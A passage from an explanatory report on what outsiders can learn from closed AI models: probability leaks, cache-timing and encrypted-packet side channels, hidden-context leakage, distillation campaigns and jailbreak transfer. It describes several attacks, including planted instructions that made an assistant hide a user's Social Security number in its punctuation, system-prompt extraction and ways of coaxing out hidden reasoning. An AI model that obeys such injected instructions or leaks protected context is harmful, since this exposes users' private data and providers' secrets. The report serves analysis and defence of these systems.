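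The two groups disagreed about whether providers should respond to the leak. Finlayson's group thought providers did not need to change their APIs, because the leak also helps honest customers. The set of outputs a model can produce acts as a signature, which changes if the provider quietly replaces or retrains the model. Editing the hidden system prompt changes the logits but not the signature. An auditor could also catch a company selling somebody else's open model as its own, though a little retraining would defeat that test. These checks let Saltzer and Schroeder's sceptical user find out whether he is getting what he paid for. The case for leaving the leak open is strong if it reveals only the model's width. A developer might still reasonably worry about what researchers will extract next, and access to complete probabilities also makes it easier to train an imitation.

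By 2026, OpenAI let customers see probabilities for some models but not others. Its API reference page *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Users compared results in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 returned the probabilities of up to five alternatives. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but produced a server error when one user requested two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but still had errors with GPT-5.4 mini. For other models in the series, the expected error message was that reasoning models do not support the feature. APIs for reasoning models often reject logit bias too, which was the other feature the 2024 method needed.

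In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer wrote that his document-search software had used the probabilities to judge how confident the model was in its answers. He lost that ability when he moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini. It isn't clear that security was the reason. One user replied that OpenAI had not offered probabilities for any reasoning model since o1-preview. These forum posts are users' observations, not statements of company policy.

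### What response times reveal

Even if an API returns only text, a customer can measure how long the text takes to arrive. Caching causes much of the variation in that time. A model must process the whole prompt before it writes anything, and the server can store the intermediate results. If the next prompt begins with the same words, the server reuses those results and the first token of the answer arrives sooner.

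Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024, in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, so that nobody else could have sent the same text, and then sent prompts with the same opening from a second account. For each test they compared 250 of the resulting response times with 250 for fresh random prompts, and counted a difference only if the chance of seeing it without caching was below one in 100 million. They found caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI, one customer's prompt could speed up the response to another customer's.

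An OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning, shared its cache between unrelated customers. The OpenAI chat model that Gu and colleagues tested, GPT-4o mini, shared its cache only within each customer's organisation, as did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

A shared cache leaks information about users because an attacker can guess the beginning of someone's prompt, send it, and see whether the answer comes back quickly. A long private message is very hard to guess, but many applications put a few personal details into a fixed template. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), a paper on defences, describes earlier work in which Zheng and colleagues reconstructed such prompts one field at a time.

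The same measurements also provided evidence about the architecture of an OpenAI model. Stored results can be reused after the end of a prompt changes only if the model processes each token without using later ones, a design called decoder-only. Virtually all chat models work this way, but embedding models may or may not. Gu's group found that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small reused results when only the ending changed, which strongly suggests that it is decoder-only, a detail OpenAI had not disclosed.

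The two leaks need different fixes. Giving each customer a separate cache stops strangers from testing each other's prompts, but a customer can still time the answers to their own prompts and learn the same fact about the design. The provider would have to stop caching or disguise the delays to hide that fact. After Gu's group reported its results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

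Even separate caches cost money, because the provider must process the same text again for each customer. *Mirage* (2026), another paper on defences, notes that fully hiding the time difference would mean delaying cached answers until they were as slow as the slowest uncached ones, so customers would get no benefit from the cache.

Developers sometimes publish details that reveal a model's design, so outsiders can learn it without measuring the model. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, published the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) for its embedding model. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) points out that the tokenizer's type showed that the model was probably a variant of BERT, a well-known open model. The paper's imitation of Cohere's model, itself built from BERT, worked better than its imitation of OpenAI's.

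### What an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted traffic

Some leaks don't require an account. Chat services encrypt their traffic, so an internet provider or someone on the same café Wi-Fi cannot read it. But the usual encryption preserves length:

$$\text{size of encrypted data} = \text{size of original data} + \text{a constant}$$

Most services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. If each piece contains one token, a 12-letter token makes an encrypted packet nine bytes longer than a three-letter token does. An eavesdropper sees a series of packet sizes and arrival times that depends on the answer.

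In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and times reveal the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 hosted models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart using only this data. They held back 20 of the 100 versions from training to test whether the classifiers recognised new wordings.

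They then considered a case where only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms.

The experiment was too small to show that the attack never raises false alarms. With at most 11,716 unrelated questions per model, the researchers could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, an eavesdropper who catches 20% of the relevant conversations would get about five false alarms for every correct one. McDonald and Bar Or recommend caution because they extrapolated from the test data. They also tested only one topic. However, more training data improved the attack, and an eavesdropper could watch the same person over many conversations. The leak is real, but its usefulness for mass surveillance is less certain.

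The researchers tried three defences: adding random text to each packet, sending several tokens at once, and inserting fake packets. On the models they used for a summary comparison, none lowered the classifiers' score by more than five percentage points. Sending five tokens at a time worked much better on most other models, though it makes the text appear in bursts. Fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. Microsoft's blog post about the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), reports that OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had deployed protections. OpenAI added a field of random text of varying length to each piece of the answer, and Microsoft copied the idea in its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure too small to be practical. But it was checking its own product, and the classifiers' score there had fallen only from 97.5% to 92.9%.

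OpenAI published this defence without weakening it much, because an eavesdropper who knows that each packet contains random padding still doesn't know how much. The defence resembles Swire's pits that move every night, and it satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle better than a secret scheme for disguising the packets would.

These packet leaks mostly harm users, and keeping a model's weights secret doesn't reduce that harm. But traffic patterns can also expose a provider's secrets. An abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reports an attack that extracted text from a confidential data store used for prediction, at more than 25 tokens a second. The abstract recommends padding packets and sending tokens in groups, much as McDonald and Bar Or do.

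### System prompts and secrets in the context

A model's context is all the text it can use when it writes an answer, including the system prompt, the conversation and any documents or stored facts about the user. Developers often include text that they don't want the user to see. They may instruct the model not to reveal it, but the model still uses it to calculate every word of its answer.

The most obvious way to get a system prompt is to ask the model to repeat it, and training the model to refuse does not fully protect the prompt. Finlayson's group cites earlier work in which Morris and colleagues reconstructed hidden prompts from the probabilities a model gave to its possible next tokens. This kind of reconstruction takes far fewer requests once someone has mapped the model's outputs. The group estimates that each complete list of probabilities then takes about 800 requests instead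 of 25,000.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's ordinary text can reveal a secret that the model never states. The researchers put a random number of one, two, four or eight digits into the system prompts of eight commercial models, with an instruction never to reveal it. None of the models revealed the number in 160 direct requests. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as a list of random four-digit numbers. They used 1,000 secrets for each model and length, and collected ten answers to each prompt. They trained small language models to guess the secret from the answers, then tested them on secrets not used in training.

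| Length of the secret | Best result |
|---|---|
| 2 digits | 100% of secrets recovered from Claude Opus 4.6 and from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 digits | 82% of secrets recovered from Claude Opus 4.6, 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits recovered from Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 10% by chance |

There are only 100 two-digit numbers, so the guessing program's training data probably included nearly all of them. The four-digit result is more impressive, since 1,000 secrets cover at most a tenth of the 10,000 possibilities. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, had no measurable leak for secrets of four or more digits.

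Fairoze and colleagues think the leak happens because models avoid the number they are protecting. Suppose a model produces 1,000 random two-digit numbers and must not mention 47. If it picks evenly among the other 99, the chance that any given one never appears is about $(98/99)^{1000}$, or 0.004%. If 47 is the only number missing, it is almost certainly the secret. Real models produce some numbers more often than others, so the researchers had to train a program to find the pattern.

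Several results support this explanation. When the context contained other numbers of the same length, the program could recover only the protected one. Stricter instructions also made Claude Opus 4.6 leak more. The program guessed 5% of digits correctly after a brief instruction, which is no better than chance, and 64% after a long and emphatic one. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more, but this mostly reflects a gap between models that leak and models that don't, and it can't be used to rank the ones that leak.

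The attack works only if the attacker knows the length of the secret and the instruction singles out the protected value. A general request to be discreet gave the program no usable signal. The researchers did not test passages of free text, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can reconstruct a whole system prompt this way. They also tried to infer from routine answers which facts about a user Claude Opus 4.6 had in its context. Their classifier detected 64% of the facts that were there, but also flagged about 32% of those that were not. They tested only one user profile.

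In another experiment, the attacker planted instructions that made a personal assistant encode a US Social Security number in its punctuation. In 70 trials with each model, the researchers recovered all nine digits from Claude Opus 4.6 in 52 and from Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29. Neither model disclosed the number in 350 direct requests. Claude wrote the number in plain text in 69 of its 70 trials, so the encoding was unnecessary for that model.

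Because all customers share the same weights, an attacker can train the guessing program once per model and use it against every user. The developer could in principle train a model to mention a protected number exactly as often as any other, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible piece of text.

It is safer to keep secrets out of the model's context. If an assistant needs a password to open a customer's account, ordinary software can hold the password and open the account at the model's request, after checking that the user is allowed to access it. Likewise, if a system prompt limits refunds to $50, the payment software should also enforce the limit, so that a customer who reads the prompt or persuades the model to ignore it still can't get a larger refund. A developer may still prefer to hide a system prompt from rivals, but should write it assuming that users will eventually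 read it.

### What each secret costs to uncover

The costs below are for the experiments and exclude the researchers' time. Most of the experiments used models from 2024 to early 2026.

| Secret | What reveals it | Cost to the outsider | Available fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the model | Probabilities combined with logit bias | $1 to $800 | Restrict either feature, at customers' expense |
| Final layer | The same | $4 to $12 for small models; an estimated $2,000 to $8,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo | The same, or a different final layer |
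| All other layers | No known method for large models | Unknown | None needed yet |
| Type of architecture | Cache timing, or a published tokenizer | A few thousand timed requests, or nothing | Disguise the delays; publish less |
| Another user's prompt | Timing of a shared cache | Timed requests and a good guess at the opening words | Separate caches, with higher computing costs |
| Topic of a user's conversation | Sizes and timing of encrypted packets | A place on the network and about 20,000 training queries per model | Random padding or larger packets; both only reduce the leak |
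| System prompt | Direct requests, or reconstruction from probabilities | From nothing to many thousands of requests | Put nothing in it that must stay secret |
| Short number in the context | Ordinary answers | Thousands of training queries, once per model | Keep the number outside the context |

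## Can others reproduce a closed model without stealing it?

A rival that cannot recover a closed model's weights through its API can still train its own model on the closed model's answers. It can also build a comparable model without any access to the closed model.

### From solving equations to imitation

Research on copying models through APIs largely began with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), in which Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied small models on commercial services. One common type, logistic regression, takes $d$ facts about a case, such as a loan applicant's age and income. It multiplies each fact by a weight, adds a constant $b$ and converts the total into a probability $p$. Anyone who sees $p$ can reverse the last step:

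$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Each answer is then one linear equation, and $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough to find all the weights. With two facts, the query (0, 0) gives $b$, (1, 0) gives $w_1 + b$, and (0, 1) gives $w_2 + b$. Tramèr's group copied two such models on Amazon's service with 650 and 1,485 queries. Withholding the probabilities made extraction require more queries but did not prevent it.

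No comparable method works for a whole large language model, so people who want its abilities use its answers as training material instead.

### How distillation works

Distillation involves a teacher, which is the model to imitate, and a student, which learns from it. The student has usually been through pretraining already, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns language and general knowledge from a huge amount of text. The developer then:

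1. collects prompts in the areas where the student should improve,
2. sends them to the teacher and stores the answers,
3. throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the result of a calculation,
4. adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to write the answers that remain.

AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google popularised the name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In their method, the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities. Applied to a language model, training minimises

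$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Hinton and colleagues also divided the logits by a number called the temperature, to give unlikely tokens more influence. At a temperature of 2, logits of 2, 1 and 0 produce probabilities of about 51%, 31% and 19%, instead of 67%, 24% and 9%.

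A customer of a closed model usually gets only text. The student must then learn from the tokens that the teacher happened to pick:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Learning from the chosen tokens alone is less efficient than learning from the full probabilities. One list of probabilities shows that the second token has a 24% chance, while estimating that figure from chosen tokens to within roughly one percentage point would take about 1,800 samples. But averaged over many samples, $L_{\text{text}}$ equals $L_{\text{full}}$. Hiding the probabilities therefore forces a distiller to collect more data but does not, in principle, put any of the teacher's behaviour out of reach. A distiller has little reason to repeat one prompt 1,800 times, since the student can learn more from 1,800 different prompts.

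### What the student learns and what it misses

Developers can easily copy a closed model's style, which can make the copy seem more capable than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The imitations had learned to sound confident and well organised, but they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tests of factual knowledge and other skills that the training examples barely covered. The researchers concluded that an open developer would gain more from a better base model than from more imitation data.

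A strong student can gain much more in a narrow area. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's written reasoning. A 32-billion-weight student solved 72.6% of the problems from a US mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces the successful ones, but that version solved only 47%. So a developer can sometimes get better results by training a model on another model's worked solutions than by having it find its own, at least in mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

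The student still needs its own pretraining, which provides most of its broad knowledge. Distillation teaches it little about subjects the prompts don't cover. A distiller can greatly improve a model's coding without reproducing how the teacher handles a rare disease or an obscure language.

### Why hidden reasoning is worth extracting

The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, and a model trained on that number learns almost nothing about how to solve the next problem. The reasoning text may run to thousands of tokens and include false starts and checks. This makes it better training material, which gives developers a reason to hide it.

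Distillers have several ways around this. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. This text may differ from the reasoning Claude originally used, but a student model can learn from any explanation that works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes a less direct method, in which the customer asks the model to grade someone else's answer and explain the grading in full. The explanation reveals the model's standards for good work and how it spots errors.

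A closed model's grades can help train another model even when its reasoning is hidden. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to score answers against a list of criteria, with the scores serving as rewards for reinforcement learning. The model being trained writes its own answers rather than copying Claude's, and the developer needs only the scores.

Hidden reasoning is therefore a trade secret that a developer can only partly protect while selling the model's answers. Each way around the secrecy requires extra requests or yields poorer data, which may still hinder a distiller who needs millions of examples.

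### The accusations of 2026

US companies made most of their detailed accusations in 2026. In February, Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to "free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed.

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and an answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

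The White House made the issue government policy in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo to federal departments that foreign groups, mainly in China, were extracting American capabilities through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. But he also wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. He was more worried that foreign companies could release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, a concern reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

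Anthropic published much larger numbers in September. The table gives the latest figure for each company, taken from Anthropic's February disclosure and from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), which covers the September report.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | Added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning first |
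| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | Replayed material between sessions to extract reasoning; passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | over 13 million | Collected examples of coding and tool use |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | Forwarded requests from users of third-party programming tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | Rotated accounts, then cleaned the extracted reasoning for training |

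On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A, which accuses Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They say the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation, which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it.

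The agencies also say the requests took several routes. Some went straight to the developers' APIs, while others went through cloud providers or aggregators, which offer many companies' models in one place and strip out information about the user. The companies also used a grey market of proxies known as transfer stations to hide which country they were in. Teams shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. If a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

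### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic's evidence that the campaigns took place seems fairly strong. Anthropic reports matching IP addresses, shared payment methods and request data that corresponded to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also caught MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out, and could compare the timing with the company's public plans. But outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and Anthropic has a stake because it sells the model in question and argues that distillation strengthens the case for US chip export controls, which it supports.

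The exchange counts are weaker evidence of how much the students learned, since some of the traffic may not have been for training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot showed its customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model, sending nearly 300,000 requests this way in ten days. That would deceive the customers whether or not Moonshot kept the answers as training data.

The agencies list models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until August and September 2025. Most of the other models on the list are also newer than the original R1. DeepSeek could have used these newer models for later updates that kept the same names, but it could not have used them to train the original R1, which made the company famous.

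The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure was therefore not the full cost of building a frontier model, whether or not DeepSeek used distilled data.

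### What the Chinese side replied

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, and denied that distillation was responsible, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). VOA also reports that OpenAI later said it had disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot.

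Chinese officials have defended distillation more than they have denied it. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told US officials that it was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

They have a point about the technique, since distillation is legal and common, and the US agencies themselves call it legitimate and useful. The complaint is about fake accounts, broken terms of use and scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organisations over their own training data. Those lawsuits somewhat weaken the developers' moral position, but they don't affect whether hiding a model prevents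 imitation.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

Nobody has published a good estimate of the gains from distillation. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called them "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic could not say exactly how large they were. The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy. That is weak support for such a strong claim, because a company might collect 100 million answers and find that the last 90 million added very little.

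A proper test would be to train the same student model twice, with and without the distilled data, and compare the results. Only the Chinese companies could run this test on their own models. DeepSeek's experiment with R1 comes close and suggests that the gain from distillation can be large for reasoning. But the student in that experiment started from a capable base model, and the experiment doesn't show how the company could have trained that base model.

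Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the stage that refines a pretrained model for particular tasks. He thinks access to computing power matters more for the large pretraining runs that flagship models also need. His view fits the experiments better than the agencies' account does. Distillation probably saves a capable developer much of the time and money needed for post-training, but it helps far less if a developer lacks the hardware or staff to train a good base model.

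### Can developers stop it?

Developers have tried to stop distillers by blocking their accounts, hiding valuable text and spoiling the data they collect. All three are difficult because a distiller can ask the same questions as an ordinary programmer.

Identity checks are the most direct measure. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, and in February it tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, categories that fraudsters had been exploiting. Resellers use fake identity documents to get past these checks. If the documents fail, their agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the verification in person, according to Lawfare.

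Detection has to work across accounts. The February campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, which is high for one person but normal for someone running automated coding tools. The warning signs are clearer across a group of accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several from the advisory, including use around the clock with no idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their limits at once, and coordinated behaviour.

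Providers can share information to detect distillation spread across several companies. If a distiller splits its requests among four companies, each sees about a quarter of the traffic, and a distiller whose accounts are banned can move to the next provider. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. In Swire's model, attackers gain an advantage by sharing information, and the defenders here are trying to gain the same advantage.

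In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. Anthropic measured this by the number of reasoning tokens, which it said had become "10 to 100 times lower" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that one change prevents users from editing the conversation history and another separates Anthropic's models from each other more strictly. These changes look like responses to the replay method that Anthropic had described a month earlier, in which Moonshot carried material from one session into another.

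Both changes still work after Anthropic has announced them, which is a good sign by Kerckhoffs's standard. But the company can count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers switched to a method that was harder to detect, its figures would fall just the same. A 99% reduction might also leave enough data to be useful. It would cut Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to about 1.5 million, nearly twice as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its own student models. This comparison is rough, since Anthropic measured tokens rather than exchanges, and it assumes that the remaining data would be equally good.

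For suspected distillers, the agencies recommend more secretive measures, such as varying the answers, limiting the depth of the reasoning or quietly sending the requests to a weaker model. These measures are closer to Swire's hidden camera than to his pit, because the distiller may not notice them. A ban prompts a distiller to open another account, but poor answers may go unnoticed for weeks and contaminate the training data in the meantime.

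However, the agencies also report that the companies check the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures. A distiller could send the same difficult questions from a suspect account and a clean one and compare the results. To avoid detection, the provider would have to make the change too subtle to notice, which would also make it less harmful to the student model.

Silently degrading answers for suspected distillers would also hurt honest customers. Suppose 1% of 10,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 distillers and 99 honest customers. Those customers would pay for worse answers and have no way of knowing, an objection The Next Web also raises. Customers can at least appeal a visible ban. Silent degradation seems defensible only when the evidence against an account is very strong, and in that case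 the provider could usually close the account instead.

### The resale market

Even if every AI company stopped distilling, the transfer stations would have plenty of customers. ChinaTalk describes a market that operates openly on sites such as GitHub and Taobao and sells access to Anthropic's models for as little as 10% of the official price. Lawfare reports that the buyers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and the US government are wrong to treat the transfer stations as something a few Chinese labs designed for distillation.

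This criticism matters for both the evidence and the defences, because a network with thousands of fake accounts may mostly serve ordinary users, such as people who want help with homework. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies* likewise warns that mixed traffic makes malicious activity hard to detect. Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers also gives ordinary users a reason to pay for the same disguised access that distillers need.

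A transfer station sits between the user and the model, so its operator could also store every exchange and sell the collection. A student model trained on the collection would learn from real people's questions, and the developer would see no repetitive prompts to flag. Developers can make this market more expensive, but they can't remove it while many people want a product they aren't allowed to buy.

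### Catching up without copying

A competitor could catch up with Claude or GPT without ever querying them, even if their weights stay secret. It can read published research, hire experienced people and buy better chips. It also knows that models this capable can be built, which saves it from spending money on approaches that might have failed.

The usual measure of how quickly others catch up is the open-weight lag, the time between the first closed model to reach some level of ability and the first open-weight model to match it. If a closed model reaches a score in January and an open-weight model reaches the same score in May, the lag is four months.

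In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag at four months. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one scale. Not every model has taken every test, so Epoch estimates a capability $C_m$ for each model and a difficulty $D_b$ for each benchmark that best explain the scores available:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

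Here $\alpha_b$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Two models can then be compared even if they were evaluated on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. This narrower measure is a better guide to the danger from hackers than a general index, but two models are a small sample. Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. That is a slightly different comparison, because some Chinese models are closed and some US ones are open.

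None of these figures separates independent work from distillation. Public comparisons also measure the lag from a closed model's release, but its developer may have been using it privately for months, in which case the lag behind the best existing model is longer. And if developers of open models train heavily for benchmarks, or distil the skills that benchmarks measure, the index may understate the gap in everyday use. Kratsios's remark about models that only appear to match American ones applies here too.

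### What can defenders do with four months?

A four-month delay is useful only if defenders get the new ability first. Suppose a closed model can find a type of software flaw that earlier models missed, and an open model will be able to do the same 120 days later. If the developer gives maintainers of important software access on the first day, they might need 30 days to find and repair the flaws and another 60 to get most users to install the update, which leaves 30 days to spare. If the developer waits 90 days before giving them access, they have only 30 days left, and most users are still exposed when the open model is released.

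Some systems take much longer to repair. A hospital machine that receives one update a year may stay vulnerable for eight months after the open model comes out, even if the manufacturer had an early warning. No update protects against the misuse of general knowledge, such as help with making a weapon. In such cases, the delay gives governments time to prepare but does not remove the danger.

The delay also starts again with each new model. A developer that stays ahead can keep its newest abilities exclusive for a few months at a time, but anyone with enough hardware will already have access to the abilities of last year's model.

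The gap may soon change. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in certain overseas data centres. VOA reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected that month, was already behind schedule and could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

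If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much anti-distillation measures contributed, because the chip rule came only weeks after Anthropic announced its new defences. Chan's distinction provides a partial test, since losing distilled data should first slow the smaller updates between flagship models, while a chip shortage should mainly delay the flagships themselves.

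## Do hidden weights and limited access make a model harder to misuse?

A rival that trains its own model decides what that model will refuse. But someone who wants Claude or GPT to help with a cyberattack, and can't train a comparable model, has to use the developer's service. He can't edit the model, and the developer can screen his requests, monitor his account, ban him and fix any weakness he finds.

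A developer must keep a model's weights secret to stop misusers from editing the model. It can screen requests, ban users and make repairs because it controls the servers. In a risk report, Anthropic lists seven separate measures against chemical and biological misuse, and only one of them, security for the weights, keeps the weights secret. The others are real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response.

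Someone has often already removed the refusals from an open-weight model. CBS News found more than 8,000 models by searching for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

Keeping a model's weights closed doesn't guarantee good safeguards. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, the institute's experts broke the safeguards of open-weight systems much faster than those of the best-defended closed systems, but about as fast as those of some less well-defended closed ones. Basic, widely available techniques worked against some recent systems. More capable models weren't reliably safer, as capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The effort a developer had put into defences mattered most.

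### Why an attacker can do without the weights

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. Someone with the weights can look for one by calculating gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the model's output. A customer of a closed model can only change the input and see the output.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that gradient methods, which require access to the weights, are still unreliable against language models because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. They generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. They also tested a system prompt that its designers had optimised to prevent harmful answers. A gradient method got past it in 96% of cases, and a method that learned by trial and error did so in 98%. Against this defence, at least, having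 the weights gave an attacker no advantage.

An attacker can also develop an attack on one model and use it on another. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute for an image classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They altered images until the substitute misclassified them, and the hosted classifier misclassified 84% of the same images.

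Andy Zou and colleagues tried something similar with language models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They developed attacks on open models and tested them on closed ones. The attacks worked on about 66% of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2, so an attacker can't count on an attack carrying over. When one does, the attacker regains some of the ability to practise in private that Aitel described for ordinary software, because the developer's logs contain only the final attempts. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026), a paper on defences, cites attacks that carry over between models as one reason automated methods have become important.

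Models from different companies also share weaknesses. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three revealed every secret, Gemini and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds and Claude after a longer attempt. This shows that one general method can work against several companies' models even when their weights are unpublished. The attacker adapted to each model's replies, so identical text may not work on all three.

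### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

An attacker who doesn't need the weights may still be hampered by not knowing how the safeguards work. Research on image classifiers shows why a developer shouldn't rely on this secrecy. By 2018, researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier misread them. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and found that seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker.

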